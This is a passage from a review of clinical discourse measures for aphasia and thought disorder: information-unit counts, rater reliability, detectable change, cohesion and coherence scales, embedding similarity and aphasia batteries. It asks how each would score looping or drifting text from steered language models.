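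Percentages like these do not correct for chance agreement, and researchers have often reported nothing else. *Test–Retest Reliability of Microlinguistic Information Derived From Spoken Discourse* (Stark, Alexander and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2017 review by Pritchard and colleagues of 76 studies that measured information in aphasic discourse. Nine of those studies tested whether raters agreed with their own earlier scores, and all nine used percentage agreement. For main concepts, the Parkinson's study described earlier did report a statistic that corrects for chance, a kappa above 0.8.

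Stark and colleagues found that the ICC between their two raters for the percentage of CIUs was 0.965 at the first session and 0.979 at the second. These are excellent figures, but the samples ranged from healthy speech to aphasia, and that much variation raises an ICC. The raters had also trained together and discussed difficult cases while scoring.

Rater agreement depends heavily on the task. Oelschlaeger and Thorne (1999) applied the CIU rules to the natural conversation of one person with moderate aphasia. Their raters agreed well on which items were words, but agreement on CIUs never exceeded 63%, and a rater scoring the same material twice reached only 72%. They traced 72% of the disagreements to gaps in the rules, which Nicholas and Brookshire had designed for one person talking about a set subject.

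Much steered text is closer to that conversation than to a picture description. The questions used to test persona vectors, such as what to tell colleagues after a missed deadline, have many good answers that share few words. A CIU scorer would have to decide what is relevant and accurate without a picture to check against. *Impaired discourse content in aphasia* had a small version of this problem with questions about patients' lives, and credited relevant statements whether or not they were true.

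### Stability from one session to the next

Clinicians need to know how much a score varies when the patient has not changed. In *Speech sample size and test-retest stability of connected speech measures*, Brookshire and Nicholas (1994) gave ten prompts to 20 adults with aphasia and 20 without brain damage. The prompts included personal questions, procedures such as washing dishes, single pictures and picture sequences. Brookshire and Nicholas repeated the test in a later session, then recalculated the scores from random subsets of each person's responses.

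Stability rose with the size of the sample, steeply up to four or five prompts and slowly after that. The correlation between sessions for the percentage of CIUs was as low as 0.32 with a single prompt and 0.98 with five or ten. Brookshire and Nicholas recommended four or five prompts, or 300 to 400 words for their patients, as the best balance between stability and effort. A single answer the length of passage A or B is far too short by that standard.

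Later studies found less stability. Boyle tested 12 people with aphasia three times, two to seven days apart, on one of the five-prompt sets. The correlations between sessions for the percentage of CIUs ranged from 0.61 to 0.95. The low values came largely from one man who said nearly twice as many words in the second session without conveying more information. Without him, the correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.93.

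Fassbender tested 18 people three times over four weeks and found similar correlations, from 0.73 to 0.95. But eight people's scores differed by at least 10 percentage points between sessions, whereas none of Brookshire and Nicholas' patients with aphasia had varied by more than 10. Fassbender suggests that practice may explain the difference. Brookshire and Nicholas gave every participant practice tasks beforehand, with advice on what to add if an answer was unsatisfactory, and the later studies did not.

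The strongest recent result on test-retest reliability comes from Stark and colleagues, who gave five AphasiaBank tasks to 23 people with aphasia and 24 without brain damage, then repeated them about eight days later. Averaged over the five tasks, the ICC for the percentage of CIUs was 0.95 in the group with aphasia and 0.89 in the healthy group. It was usually lower on single tasks. On the sandwich task, which is closest to the two recipes, it was between 0.5 and 0.75 in the group with aphasia and below 0.5 in the healthy group.

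Main concepts were moderately stable in Boyle's study. The correlations were 0.85 to 0.88 for accurate, complete concepts and 0.83 to 0.92 for absent ones. For inaccurate concepts they were only 0.23 to 0.41, probably because patients produced just zero to six of them, which left little variation to correlate. Unfortunately, a strict scorer needs the "inaccurate" category for passage B.

Separating faults by type can reduce stability too. Boyle also recorded the percentage of clause-like units with signs of word-finding trouble. The correlations were 0.76 to 0.94 for units with any such sign, but 0.46 to 0.85 for units with a repetition and 0.38 to 0.63 for units with a wrong word. In *Stability of Word-Retrieval Errors With the AphasiaBank Stimuli* (2015), Boyle found poor stability for error rates when scoring each type of story separately and better stability when combining them.

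The proposed separate codes for repeated, irrelevant and inaccurate words would tell passages A and B apart, but each would probably need a larger sample than the overall percentage does. Severe loops may be an exception, because noise would affect the count much less when a model repeats one sentence dozens of times than when a patient sometimes repeats a word.

### The smallest detectable change

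A correlation doesn't tell a therapist whether one patient's rise from 50% to 58% is real. For that, researchers convert it into the units of the score. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical size of the random error in a single score:

SEM = SD × √(1 − ICC)

where SD is the standard deviation of scores across the people or texts tested. The smallest detectable change is the difference between two scores that random error alone would exceed only 5% of the time:

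smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

The √2 is there because both scores contain error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence.

Suppose the percentages of CIUs in a set of steered answers have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the ICC is 0.8, the SEM is 4.5 points and the smallest detectable change is 12.4. If the ICC is 0.6, the SEM is 6.3 points and the smallest detectable change is 17.5. A 14-point fall, from 60% to 46%, after an increase in steering strength would count as real damage in the first case but could be noise in the second.

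Boyle uses 1.65 instead of 1.96, as do Stark and colleagues, which gives 90% confidence and a lower threshold. With 1.65, Stark and colleagues put the smallest detectable change in the percentage of CIUs at 10 points for people with aphasia. With 1.96, it would be about 12. Boyle's figures range from 9 to 23 points, depending on which two sessions are compared. For accurate, complete main concepts, Boyle's threshold is seven concepts in a group that averaged 10 or 11, so a patient's score would have to change by well over half the average before a therapist could be confident that anything had changed.

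These thresholds apply to one person tested twice. Group averages are much steadier, which is why Boyle considers several measures good enough for research but not for decisions about a patient. Fassbender also found the percentage of CIUs stable for the group but unstable for 10 of the 18 individuals. Measurement error could explain much of that individual instability, because Fassbender judged individuals against the SEM. If errors are normally distributed, two scores from an unchanged person will differ by more than one SEM about 48% of the time.

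The SEM can also show that a group with a lower ICC has less noisy scores. In Stark and colleagues' study, the healthy group had the lower ICC (0.89 compared with 0.95) but also the smaller SEM (3 points compared with 4). Its ICC was lower because healthy speakers' scores were much closer together. Mildly steered text is likely to resemble that group, so a low ICC there would not prove that the scoring was careless. The SEM can be calculated the same way for judge ratings.

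### Automated scoring

Manual scoring is slow. *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (Pittman, Medina-Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports that two trained raters needed about five months to score and cross-check the samples for Stark and colleagues' study. Steering experiments can produce thousands of answers in an afternoon, so CIUs are practical for them only if software can do most of the scoring.

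In 2025, Pittman and colleagues trained five conventional classifiers on descriptions of a picture of a cat rescue, using 130 transcripts from people with and without aphasia. All five were 99.5% accurate at telling words from non-words. The best was 82.4% accurate at telling CIUs from other words. That is only about three percentage points better than calling every word a CIU, since the published precision and recall imply that about 79% of the words in the test data were CIUs.

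In the 2026 study, Pittman and colleagues gave the task to four small language models with no further training. They used 16 transcripts of people describing the same cat rescue picture and compared the models' labels with labels that two human raters agreed on. The models did badly when given only the rules. With worked examples in the prompt, three of the four reached average F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.82. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of words labelled as CIUs that are CIUs) and recall (the share of real CIUs that the model finds).

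About 65.5% of the words were CIUs, so labelling every word as a CIU would give an F1 of 0.79. Only one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, scored higher. The models' kappas were between 0.19 and 0.27, whereas two human raters who agreed on 90% of the words would have a kappa of nearly 0.8 if two-thirds of the words were CIUs.

The models also tended to over-count CIUs. Llama found about 95% of the real CIUs, but largely because it accepted most words. Its precision and recall imply that it labelled nearly 90% of words as CIUs, while people labelled about two-thirds. The models over-counted most for speakers with moderate aphasia, whose speech sounds informative but contains distortions and incomplete statements. There was too little speech from people with severe aphasia to test. A scorer with this bias would make damaged text like passage B look healthier than it is.

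Pittman and colleagues fed each transcript to the models in chunks of about 16 words, which would cause trouble with loops. If passage A were split this way, a model scoring the second chunk would not have the earlier text showing that the pasta is already in the water. For steered text, the scorer would need the whole answer at once.

Pittman and colleagues chose these models, which had at most 8 billion parameters, because a clinic could run them on a single graphics card. Current frontier models are far more capable and may do much better, and the team names them as a next step. A frontier model would still need testing against human raters on damaged text, with kappa reported alongside F1.

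### Moving the counts to model text

Percentages of correct information units (CIUs) and lists of main concepts can both be used to score written output if the prompt fixes the subject. Written output also takes less work to score, because there is nothing to transcribe and hardly any doubt about which items are words. Validity is a separate problem, because a scorer may have to treat content that the steering was supposed to add as irrelevant.

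Length needs more care with models than with patients. A person who gets stuck eventually stops, or the examiner steps in, but a looping model often writes until it reaches its word limit. If passage A had gone on to repeat its second instruction 50 times, it would still have 9 CIUs, but in 303 words, and its score would fall from 33% to 3% even though the loop was of the same kind. A low percentage may reflect the limit as much as the steering, which is the problem of Boyle's talkative patient on a larger scale. Researchers would need to use the same limit throughout and report the number of CIUs as well as the percentage.

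Rates per minute do not transfer to model text, because a model's writing speed depends on its hardware and software, and it can produce a repeating loop as quickly as a good recipe. This is a loss, because CIUs per minute was among the steadiest measures in the clinical studies, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between Boyle's sessions. Boyle found only four measures stable enough for decisions about an individual after a single test: words per minute, CIUs per minute, the percentage of clause-like units containing delays, and the percentage containing fillers such as "um". All four depend on the pace or hesitations of speech, which written output lacks or only imitates.

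Models are much easier to retest than patients, who tire and remember the pictures. A researcher can generate as many fresh answers as needed at the same steering strength. If the errors are independent, averaging four answers halves the SEM. In the invented example with an ICC of 0.6, this would reduce the smallest detectable change from 17.5 points to 8.8, and averaging 16 answers would reduce it to 4.4.

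## Measuring cohesion, coherence and disordered thought

Information counts measure how much of a text is useful, but not how one sentence leads to the next. Cohesion and coherence analyses assess those connections, and psychiatrists also rate signs of disordered thinking in a patient's speech.

Several of these measures would give a lower score to passage B, in which the topic shifts from a recipe to a harbour. Most miss the loop in passage A, and some would even give that passage a perfect score because they count repetition as a valid link between sentences.

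### Counting cohesive ties

A cohesive tie is a link in meaning between two parts of a text, such as a pronoun and the noun it refers to. In *Cohesion in English* (1976), the linguists Michael Halliday and Ruqaiya Hasan described five kinds.

| Kind of tie | Example | What makes the link |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Drain the pasta. Put it in a bowl. | "It" refers to the pasta |
| Substitution | This pan is too small. Use a bigger one. | "One" stands in for "pan" |
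| Ellipsis | Some cooks add oil. Others don't. | The reader supplies the missing "add oil" |
| Conjunction | Boil the water. Then add the pasta. | "Then" gives the order of the steps |
| Lexical cohesion | Add the spaghetti. Stir the pasta once. | "Pasta" is a more general word for spaghetti |

Lexical cohesion also includes simple repetition, such as "water" appearing in two consecutive sentences. *A Corpus-Based Study of Cohesion in English Medical Texts and its Chinese Translation* numbers the sentences, finds every tie that crosses a sentence boundary, and counts the ties of each kind.

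Counting ties doesn't show whether a listener can follow them. The "it" in "Put it in a bowl" counts as a tie even if nothing earlier in the text explains what "it" is. Betty Liles, who studied stories told by children with language disorders, therefore sorted ties into three groups. A tie is complete if the listener can easily find what it refers to, incomplete if the text never supplies that information, and wrong if it leads the listener to something ambiguous.

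Glosser and Deser (1991), in *Patterns of Discourse Production among Neurological Patients with Fluent Language Disorders*, used a similar check on adults with brain damage. They counted a pronoun, a demonstrative such as "this", or the word "the" as an error if nothing in the three statements before it made its meaning clear.

In both passages, a tie connects every sentence to the one before it. By Glosser and Deser's rules, passage A has 14 working ties in 27 words: seven repeated nouns and seven uses of "the" that refer to something already mentioned. Passage B has four in 24 words, two from "the water" and one each from "boats" and "they".

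A usable recipe such as "Boil some water. Cook spaghetti in it for ten minutes. Drain, add sauce and serve." has one tie ("it") in 15 words. Counting ties therefore ranks the loop first, the drift second and the only usable recipe last, so the count alone cannot detect either failure. Checking whether the ties are complete hardly helps. On a strict reading, passage A has two incomplete ties and passage B has three, but both totals include the opening "the water", which many good recipes share.

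Glosser and Deser removed immediate repetitions of a word before scoring, so some loops would not be counted. The passage in Wei and colleagues' installation that degenerated into repetitions of "sailors" would have lost most of its text.

Real patients also produce well-connected speech that makes little sense. *Modeling Incoherent Discourse in Non-Affective Psychosis* includes an example in which the speaker goes from a remark about tension and joy to accusing the listener of looking stupid. The passage is full of "when", "then" and "therefore", but the ideas these words connect don't follow logically from each other.

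Even so, tie counts can be informative about patients. In *Discourse Measures to Differentiate Between Mild Cognitive Impairment and Healthy Aging*, the proportion of cohesive words distinguished people with mild cognitive impairment from healthy people better than the other measures did. But this measure includes exact repetitions, so a model stuck in a loop would raise its score with every repeat.

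The evidence that dementia impairs cohesion is mixed. In *Narrative discourse in Persian-speaking patients with mild Alzheimer's disease*, the patients did worse on cohesion than healthy people, but Glosser and Deser's patients with Alzheimer's did not.

Glosser and Deser's two raters agreed on 86% of their cohesion scores, without correction for chance. *Focus*, a 2024 test of Halliday and Hasan's cohesion categories on ten abstracts, notes that there are no reliability data for texts as long as a research article.

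### Rating local and global coherence

Coherence ratings depend on meaning rather than particular words. Global coherence is how well a statement fits the overall topic, and local coherence is how well it fits the statement before it. The title of *Going off the rails* refers to speech with low global coherence, which strays from the topic even if each remark follows naturally from the last.

Glosser and Deser interviewed 44 people about their families and a past job. Nine had fluent aphasia after a stroke, nine had probable Alzheimer's disease, nine had a severe head injury and 17 were healthy. The raters divided each transcript into statements, each a main clause and anything attached to it, and scored every statement from 1 to 5 for each kind of coherence. They rated only the first 20 statements on each topic, because people who talk longer are more likely to stray.

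One patient with Alzheimer's disease began an answer about work with "I was mostly into retailing type of work", which scored 5 for both local and global coherence. The patient then mentioned getting married at thirty-six and added, "And I had a child right away." That statement scored 5 for local coherence because it follows from the remark about marriage, but 1 for global coherence because it has nothing to do with work.

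The three patient groups had different profiles. The table shows how each compared with the healthy group.

| | Fluent aphasia | Alzheimer's disease | Head injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | More | No clear difference | More |
| Wrong words | More | No clear difference | More |
| Incomplete ties | More | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Global coherence | No clear difference | Lower | Lower |
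| Local coherence | No clear difference | No clear difference | Lower |

The three groups had similar overall severity ratings on a standard aphasia examination, but the separate measures distinguished them. This is good evidence that clinical measures can be finer-grained than a single score, at least for patients.

It comes from a small study, though. One of the two raters knew which group each person belonged to, and the head-injury patients were on average about thirty years younger than the healthy group.

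Later studies often use a four-point scale for global coherence. In TalkBank's *Coherence*, a statement scores 4 if it is "overtly related to the stimulus", 3 if it is related but includes some tangential material or leaves the listener to infer the topic, 2 if it is only remotely connected, and 1 if it is entirely unrelated or merely comments on the task.

In *Considering a multi-level approach to understanding maintenance of global coherence*, Wright and Capilouto (2012) used this scale to score stories people told from wordless picture books. The 15 healthy adults averaged 4.0, the highest possible score, and the 15 people with aphasia averaged 2.8.

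Glosser and Deser had found no such difference for aphasia. Wright and Capilouto suggest that the difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. Everyone given a picture book has the same content to describe, whereas memories of family and work vary so much that a difference between groups could be missed. The types of aphasia also differed between the studies.

### What the coherence scales do with a loop

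Scoring the two recipes sentence by sentence gives roughly these results.

| | Passage A (loop) | Passage B (drift) |
|---|---|---|
| Global coherence, out of 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 (mean 5.0) | 5, 1, 1, 3 (mean 2.5) |
| Local coherence, out of 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 (mean 5.0) | 5, 3, 5, 3 (mean 4.0) |
| Global coherence, out of 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 (mean 4.0) | 4, 1, 1, 2 (mean 2.0) |

Passage B has a low global score and a fairly high local score because its ideas follow smoothly from one to the next but drift away from the subject. A CIU count could not detect this pattern.

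The coherence measures fail completely on passage A, which repeats itself in a loop. Its global coherence is perfect because every sentence is about cooking pasta. Its local coherence is also perfect because Glosser and Deser count repetition among the relations that make a statement coherent with the previous one. On the four-point scale, the passage matches the average score of Wright and Capilouto's healthy storytellers.

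The four-point scale has no rule for exact repetition. Leaman and Edmonds (2021), in *Measuring Global Coherence in People With Aphasia During Unstructured Conversation*, learned from one of its developers that the original speakers had never repeated themselves exactly. When they adapted the scale to conversation, they added a rule that raters score repetition as usual if it is for emphasis or in reply to a partner, and leave out any other repetition. Under that rule, only the first two sentences of passage A would count, and the passage would still average 4.0.

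Several other clinical measures penalise repetition. Researchers can also label the type of fault instead of relying on the average score. In *Evaluating informative content and global coherence in fluent and non-fluent aphasia*, Hazamy and Obermeyer (2020) sorted statements with low global coherence scores into seven types of error, including repeated, off-topic, incorrect and incomplete statements, and comments on the task itself.

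Hazamy and Obermeyer also describe a 1995 study in which Christiansen looked for such patterns in mild aphasia. People with conduction aphasia mainly repeated content, while those with Wernicke's aphasia tended to say irrelevant things. These faults resemble those in passages A and B. But applying Hazamy and Obermeyer's method to steered text would require labelling every statement, because the error analysis would otherwise miss a repeated sentence with a perfect global score.

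In Hazamy and Obermeyer's study of 31 people, those with fluent aphasia made more kinds of coherence error than those with non-fluent aphasia, but had higher average scores. Leaman and Edmonds calculated that only 3.6% of the low-scoring statements were off-topic. Most were unfinished sentences or comments on the task. So although the scale works for this kind of aphasic speech, it has had little testing on the kind of drift that language models produce.

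### How far raters agree on coherence

Glosser and Deser's raters agreed on 79% of coherence scores, the lowest agreement for any of their measures. Raters have since done better with the four-point scale. Its designers suspected that five levels gave raters too many options, because earlier studies had seldom used all five. When people with aphasia told two different stories, their average scores correlated at 0.955 on the four-point scale and 0.614 on the five-point scale. *Evaluating measures of global coherence ability in stories in adults* (Wright, Capilouto and Koutsoftas, 2013) also reported high reliability in 50 healthy adults.

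In Leaman and Edmonds' study, two assistants each scored parts of 18 conversations that the first author had also scored. Their intraclass correlations (ICCs) with the first author's scores were 0.983 and 0.932. The ICC between conversations with different partners was 0.905. These figures are excellent, but only nine people with aphasia took part, and the 95% confidence interval for the last figure is 0.639 to 0.978.

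Averaging probably contributes to the good results, because when a rater scores fifty statements separately, many of the errors cancel out. A single rating for a whole text doesn't have this advantage. In *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* (He, Grodzki and colleagues, 2026), three experts gave speech samples one overall coherence rating from 1 to 3, and the average kappa between them was only 0.309.

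The two studies used different speakers and statistics, so their figures do not show how much scoring each statement separately helps. They do suggest testing whether a language model rates steered answers more stably when it scores each sentence and averages the scores than when it gives its usual single rating.

Mild damage would still be hard to measure. A scale on which healthy speakers average 4.0 out of 4 cannot distinguish good text from very good text, and lightly steered answers may all score near the top.

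Global coherence also overlaps with the information counts. Among Wright and Capilouto's healthy storytellers, the percentage of information units, a measure much like the percentage of CIUs, accounted for 76% of the variation in global coherence. In the group with aphasia, that percentage and variety of vocabulary together accounted for about 85% of the variation on one story. On the other story, variety of vocabulary was the only significant predictor, accounting for 59% of the variation. A researcher who reports both measures is therefore partly measuring the same thing twice.

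### The Thought, Language and Communication scale

Psychiatrists have studied wandering speech for longer than most aphasia researchers have, because it is a common sign of schizophrenia. They use the term "formal thought disorder" for a disruption in the flow and structure of a person's thinking, which they infer mainly from speech. In 1979, the psychiatrist Nancy Andreasen published the Thought, Language and Communication scale for rating it.

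The scale has 18 items, which a clinician scores from 0 (absent) to 3 or 4 (extremely severe). Three of them are especially relevant to steered text:

- **Derailment** is a slide from one idea to another that is only loosely related or unrelated. Passage B derails when it moves from water to a harbour.
- **Tangentiality** is an oblique or irrelevant reply to a question. A model that answered the request for a recipe by talking about boats from the first sentence would be tangential.
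- **Perseveration** is repetition that no longer fits, as in passage A.

A speaker can show any of these faults in grammatical sentences, and steered models often derail this way. A separate item for incoherence covers speech that is hard to understand at all. Unlike the coherence scales, this scale counts looping as a fault, separate from drift.

The distinction is lost unless researchers report the score for each item. *Inner Speech and Clarity of Self-Concept in Thought Disorder and Auditory-Verbal Hallucinations* adds the items into one total. *Differential structural cortical correlates of positive, negative, and linguistic control formal thought disorder dimensions in schizophrenia* uses three dimensions, but derailment, tangentiality and perseveration all fall under disorganisation, which is the average of ten items. A text would average 0.3 whether it scored 3 for perseveration or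 3 for derailment, if it scored 0 for the other nine items.

Rater agreement therefore needs to be checked item by item. *Disembodied Language in Early-Onset Schizophrenia* describes the scale as reliable, and *Inner Speech* credits it with good psychometric properties, but both assessments apply to the scale as a whole. Two raters can agree on a total while one scores derailment and the other tangentiality. They could easily disagree about which of these items applies to model text, where an answer may start slightly off the question and then drift further away.

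The amount of text also matters. *Inner Speech* notes that clinicians can apply the scale to any speech sample, but *Disembodied Language* based its first ratings on about 30 minutes of conversation. One steered answer of a few sentences gives a rater far less to judge. Rating a batch of answers from the same model at the same steering strength would be closer to clinical practice.

Other scales for thought disorder define its signs differently. According to *Analysis of conceptual overlap among formal thought disorder rating scales in psychosis*, scales sometimes use different names for the same phenomenon or the same name for different phenomena. Sreeraj, Voppel and colleagues (2026), in *What is being measured by formal thought disorder scales?*, argue that this fragmentation has contributed to the neglect of thought disorder in research and clinical practice. Researchers who report "derailment"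 in a steered model should therefore state whose definition they used.

### Automated measures of cohesion

Rating every sentence by hand is too slow for most steering experiments. Two widely used programs, Coh-Metrix and TAACO (the Tool for the Automatic Analysis of Cohesion), calculate many cohesion indices in seconds. These include counts of connectives such as "because" and "then", and measures of how often nearby sentences share words.

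One simple overlap index is the proportion of neighbouring sentence pairs that share a noun. It is 4 out of 4 for passage A and 2 out of 3 for passage B, where "they" replaces "boats" in the last sentence. For the usable spaghetti recipe it is 0 out of 2. Computing the index with a program would therefore lead to the same mistake as counting ties by hand.

Both programs also report the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total. Passage A has 6 different words in 27, a ratio of 0.22. Passage B has 19 in 24, or 0.79, and the usable recipe never repeats a word, so its ratio is 1. A high overlap score with a very low type-token ratio is a useful sign of a loop. The ratio is much less useful for detecting drift, since a text can leave its topic without repeating itself. It also falls as healthy text gets longer, so comparisons are only reliable between texts of similar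 length.

### Similarity between sentences

Other automated measures try to compare meanings. A language model converts each word or sentence into an embedding, a vector whose direction represents its meaning. The similarity of two sentences with vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Rough measures of coherence are the average similarity of each sentence to the next, for local coherence, and the similarity of each sentence to the prompt, for global coherence. *The contribution of prosody to machine classification of schizophrenia* describes early examples of both methods, including work by Elvevåg and colleagues that compared patients' answers with the interviewer's questions.

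Repetition inflates the average because two identical sentences have identical vectors and a similarity of 1. Suppose the first two sentences of passage A have a similarity of 0.6. The other three pairs are exact repeats, so the average is (0.6 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4, or 0.9. A good recipe in which every pair has a similarity of 0.6 would average only 0.6. The longer the passage keeps repeating, the closer its average gets to 1.

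Scrambled text can also score high on similarity. He and colleagues compared "A fox jumped over the tree" with a scrambled version, "fox tree jumped over the a". The average similarity between neighbouring words was 0.160 for the real sentence and 0.194 for the scrambled one. The scrambled sentence also scored higher with BERT and GPT-2, two models that take context into account, although the difference for GPT-2 was only 0.001.

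Some early tests of similarity were more encouraging. In *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths* (2015), the average similarity between neighbouring sentences fell as researchers made texts more disordered. That check is relevant to drift, but it does not test what happens when a speaker gets stuck.

The same study used similarity and other speech features to predict with perfect accuracy which young people would develop psychosis. But the speech features had no significant correlation with the full set of symptoms, and a correlation of 0.57 (p = 0.046) appeared only when the analysis was restricted to two symptom totals.

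### Results across patients and languages

Similarity measures have had some success in aphasia. *The cognitive and neural underpinnings of discourse coherence in post-stroke aphasia* compared 46 patients with 20 healthy adults on a computed coherence score. The patients scored lower overall, and the gap did not differ significantly between telling a story, describing a picture and explaining a procedure. Both groups scored higher when explaining a procedure, so a steered recipe should be compared with unsteered recipes, not with stories.

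Studies of schizophrenia have found both lower and higher similarity. Early researchers expected patients' speech to jump between distant meanings, which would lower its average similarity, but He and colleagues cite several later studies that found higher similarity than in healthy speakers. They note that similarity also changes in bipolar disorder and Alzheimer's disease, so an unusual score would not point to any one condition.

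He and colleagues then ran the broadest test, calculating 131 measures on 4,800 English, 1,002 Danish and 500 Chinese texts that people had rated for coherence. The measures included averages, extremes and patterns of similarity over time, as well as perplexity. Six correlated with the ratings in the same direction in all three languages.

Average similarity between neighbouring words did not pass. When calculated with BERT, it rose with coherence in English, fell with coherence in Chinese and had no significant relationship with it in Danish. Average similarity between sentences and perplexity both passed, but nearly all the correlations were weaker than 0.3. The strongest was −0.358, for perplexity in English, where less predictable text tended to get lower ratings.

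Inconsistent human ratings explain only part of this weakness. Even a perfect measure of coherence would have a correlation with the ratings no higher than the square root of their reliability. He and colleagues report an ICC of 0.573 for their clinical ratings and describe it as comparable to agreement on the English collection. The square root of 0.573 is about 0.76, so a good measure could have reached a correlation far above 0.3.

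The measures did little better on patients' speech. He and colleagues tested the six successful measures on picture descriptions by 94 English speakers, most of whom had schizophrenia or were at high risk of psychosis. Only perplexity (p = 0.047) and a measure of how unevenly similarity was distributed across sentences (p = 0.004) were significantly related to rated coherence.

The two most familiar measures that passed in all three languages would wrongly score looping text as coherent. He and colleagues found that coherent texts tended to have higher similarity between sentences and lower perplexity. Looping text has both, as the "contentment contentment" output of Jeong's Gemma model showed for perplexity. An automated check on steered text therefore needs an upper limit on similarity between neighbouring sentences as well as a lower limit on each sentence's similarity to the prompt. Researchers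 would have to set both limits using unsteered answers to the same prompts, because some good answers, such as song lyrics with a chorus, are meant to be repetitive.

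## Aphasia batteries and their adaptation to written model output

Information counts and coherence ratings score what a speaker has said. When a patient answers a question badly, these measures can't show whether the patient misunderstood the question or understood it but couldn't find the words. An aphasia battery tests abilities such as comprehension and word-finding separately, which gives a profile of what the patient has lost and kept.

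The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB) adapts clinical aphasia testing to text written by language models. Its list of features can be used to distinguish text that loops from text that drifts, but the experts who tested it agreed only weakly about which features were present.

### The Western Aphasia Battery and its single score

The neurologist Andrew Kertesz published the Western Aphasia Battery (WAB) in 1982, and it is still among the most widely used aphasia batteries. It gives five scores out of 10, for the information content of speech, fluency, comprehension, repetition and naming. The Aphasia Quotient is twice their sum and runs from 0 to 100. Among 279 people with aphasia in the AphasiaBank collection, the quotient ranged from 10.8 to 99.6 and averaged 71.5 (Cong, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the utility of large language models for detecting and simulating language*).

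The quotient measures severity, and patients with very different impairments can have the same one. Wilson, Eriksson and colleagues (2018), in *A quick aphasia battery for efficient, reliable, and multidimensional assessment of language*, describe two people with similarly low quotients. One could not speak at all but understood single words normally and sentences fairly well, while the other had trouble understanding even single words.

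In one test of the reliability of the WAB's fluency scale, eight judges scored ten patients, and their scores correlated at 0.98 on average. Casilio (2017), in *An Auditory-Perceptual Rating of Connected Speech in Aphasia*, suggests that a single scale left the judges little room to disagree. Chong, Casilio and Wilson (2025), in *Feasibility of Auditory-Perceptual Rating of Four Dimensions of Connected Speech in Aphasia*, point out that the scale combines grammar, wrong words and the physical production of speech, so two judges could give the same score for different reasons.

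### The Quick Aphasia Battery

Wilson and colleagues designed the Quick Aphasia Battery (QAB) to produce a profile in about 15 minutes. Its eight subtests cover level of consciousness, connected speech, word comprehension, sentence comprehension, picture naming, repetition, reading aloud and motor speech. They give seven scores for separate abilities and one overall score, each from 0 to 10.

Most items have a five-point scale, so a partly correct answer earns some points. A patient who sees a picture of a harmonica and promptly says "harmonica" gets 4 points. "Harmony" gets 2, "flute" gets 1 and an unrelated word gets 0.

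The scoring also corrects for undeservedly high scores. The twelve yes/no questions are worth 48 points, but a patient could expect about 24 from guessing, so the scorer subtracts 24. A patient who says very little will make few word errors, so the scorer caps the word-error score at the score for word-finding difficulty. A looping model has the same undeserved advantage. The recipe that repeats "Add the pasta to the water" contains no wrong words, but it has only five different words that could be wrong.

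Two trained raters scored 16 patients, each of whom took the battery three times. Intraclass correlations between the raters were 0.91 to 0.99. Between sessions, they were 0.90 to 0.98 for six of the eight scores, but only 0.73 for word comprehension and 0.72 for sentence comprehension. Wilson and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the small number of forced-choice questions. In *Independent contributions of language activations in left and right temporal cortex*, most patients took an extended version with twice as many comprehension items.

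A profile depends on differences between scores, which are usually less reliable than the scores themselves. If two scores vary by about the same amount,

reliability of the difference = (average reliability − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the correlation between them. Word and sentence comprehension correlated at 0.46 among Wilson and colleagues' patients, so the difference between them would have a reliability of only about 0.49. A patient who does worse on sentences than on words one week might easily show no such gap the next.

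Wilson and colleagues call their evidence on profiles very preliminary and say that a much larger study should test these differences. They also found that one factor, overall severity, accounted for 68% of the variation in the scores, so even a battery designed to separate abilities largely measures how impaired someone is in general.

### Rating 27 features of connected speech

The TAB takes its list of faults from a different instrument, the Auditory-Perceptual Rating of Connected Speech in Aphasia (APROCSA). A rater listens twice to about five minutes of speech and, without making a transcript, scores 27 features from 0 (absent or within the normal range) to 4 (nearly always evident). The features include perseverations, abandoned utterances and off-topic remarks.

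In *Auditory-perceptual rating of connected speech in Aphasia*, Casilio, Rising and colleagues (2019) had three researchers rate 24 samples and 12 student clinicians rate eight each. They report good to excellent agreement on most features. Casilio's earlier thesis on the same system shows how much agreement depends on averaging several raters' scores. When three researchers' ratings were averaged, 25 of the 27 features had an intraclass correlation of at least 0.60, the conventional threshold for "good", but only 13 did with a single researcher and 11 with a single student.

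"Off-topic" was among the less reliable features. Casilio attributes this to the need to infer how a remark relates to the examiner's question. The low reliability is a problem for steered text because drifting off topic is one of its most common faults.

Agreement was also only moderate in *Four dimensions of naturalistic language production in aphasia after stroke* (Casilio, Kasdan and colleagues, 2024), which used the system with 118 patients in the first days after a stroke. The ICCs between the main rater and two others were 0.61 and 0.59. The team had excluded 66 people without a usable speech sample, including some who produced only stock phrases, only jargon or only unintelligible speech. The model output that collapsed into "sailors" might well have been excluded too, so these figures are weak evidence of how well raters would agree on the most damaged steered text.

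Using fewer categories does not guarantee better agreement. Factor analysis had reduced most of the 27 features to four dimensions: wrong words and sounds, scarcity of words, missing grammar, and motor speech problems. Chong and colleagues asked 17 students to rate these four directly after reading a two-page manual. The students' average ICCs with expert scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.63, and their ratings did not improve even though they saw the expert scores after every sample. The students in Casilio's thesis, who had two and a half hours of training, averaged 0.56 against the experts on all 27 features.

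### What short batteries miss

In *Efficient and effective assessment of deficits and their neural bases in stroke* (2022), Halai, De Dios Perez and colleagues gave 40 people with aphasia both an extensive set of tests and the Comprehensive Aphasia Test. The Comprehensive Aphasia Test takes one to two hours, but they call it "shallow" because it covers many abilities with few items each.

On average, 24% of patients scored in the normal range on one of the battery's subtests but showed an impairment on a longer test of a similar ability. Only about 3% showed the reverse pattern. Patients whose impairments the battery missed tended to have smaller lesions and milder aphasia.

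The figure varied from 7.5% to 62.5% depending on the pair of tests. The 62.5% comes from an uneven comparison between matching spoken words to pictures and judging synonyms, which is harder. When both tests involved matching spoken words to pictures, the shorter one missed 17.5%.
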